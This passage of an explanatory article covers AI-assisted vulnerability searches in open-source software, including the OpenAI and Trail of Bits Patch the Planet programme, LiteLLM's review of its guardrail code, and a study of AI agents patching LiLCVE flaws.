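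Other projects suggest that such searches are getting much easier. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme with the security company Trail of Bits that combines AI-assisted searches of open-source software with review by security engineers. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the programme's first week turned up hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and led to 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issues. Trail of Bits also reports that one of OpenAI's models took a day to set up a fuzzing campaign for the compression library zlib, a job that once took skilled researchers weeks. In fuzzing, a program receives huge numbers of malformed inputs.

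If review becomes this cheap, small projects will have less excuse for leaving any component unexamined. A guardrail with a few thousand lines of code would take little work to review. But attackers can run the same searches, and maintainers have to sort through the reports the tools produce. LiteLLM now requires a video of a working attack with every report because so many AI-written reports turn out to be wrong.

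Repairs haven't become easier to the same degree. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of AI agents and models on the flaws in LiLCVE and on ordinary ones. The agents were on average 10.8% less successful with the LiLCVE flaws. Typically, a patch either stopped the attack or kept the program working, but not both. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, which is well behind the current ones, so today's agents would probably do better. The difficulty of doing both is still relevant to guardrails, because a filter that stops attacks by blocking every message is useless.

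LiteLLM has since gone through Patch the Planet itself. It reports that Trail of Bits has finished its work on the code and that fixes and advisories will follow over three to four weeks. The work covered flaws reported by independent researchers and flaws that Trail of Bits found. Comparing the guardrails with the core would require Trail of Bits to publish which flaws it found itself and how much time it spent on each part.
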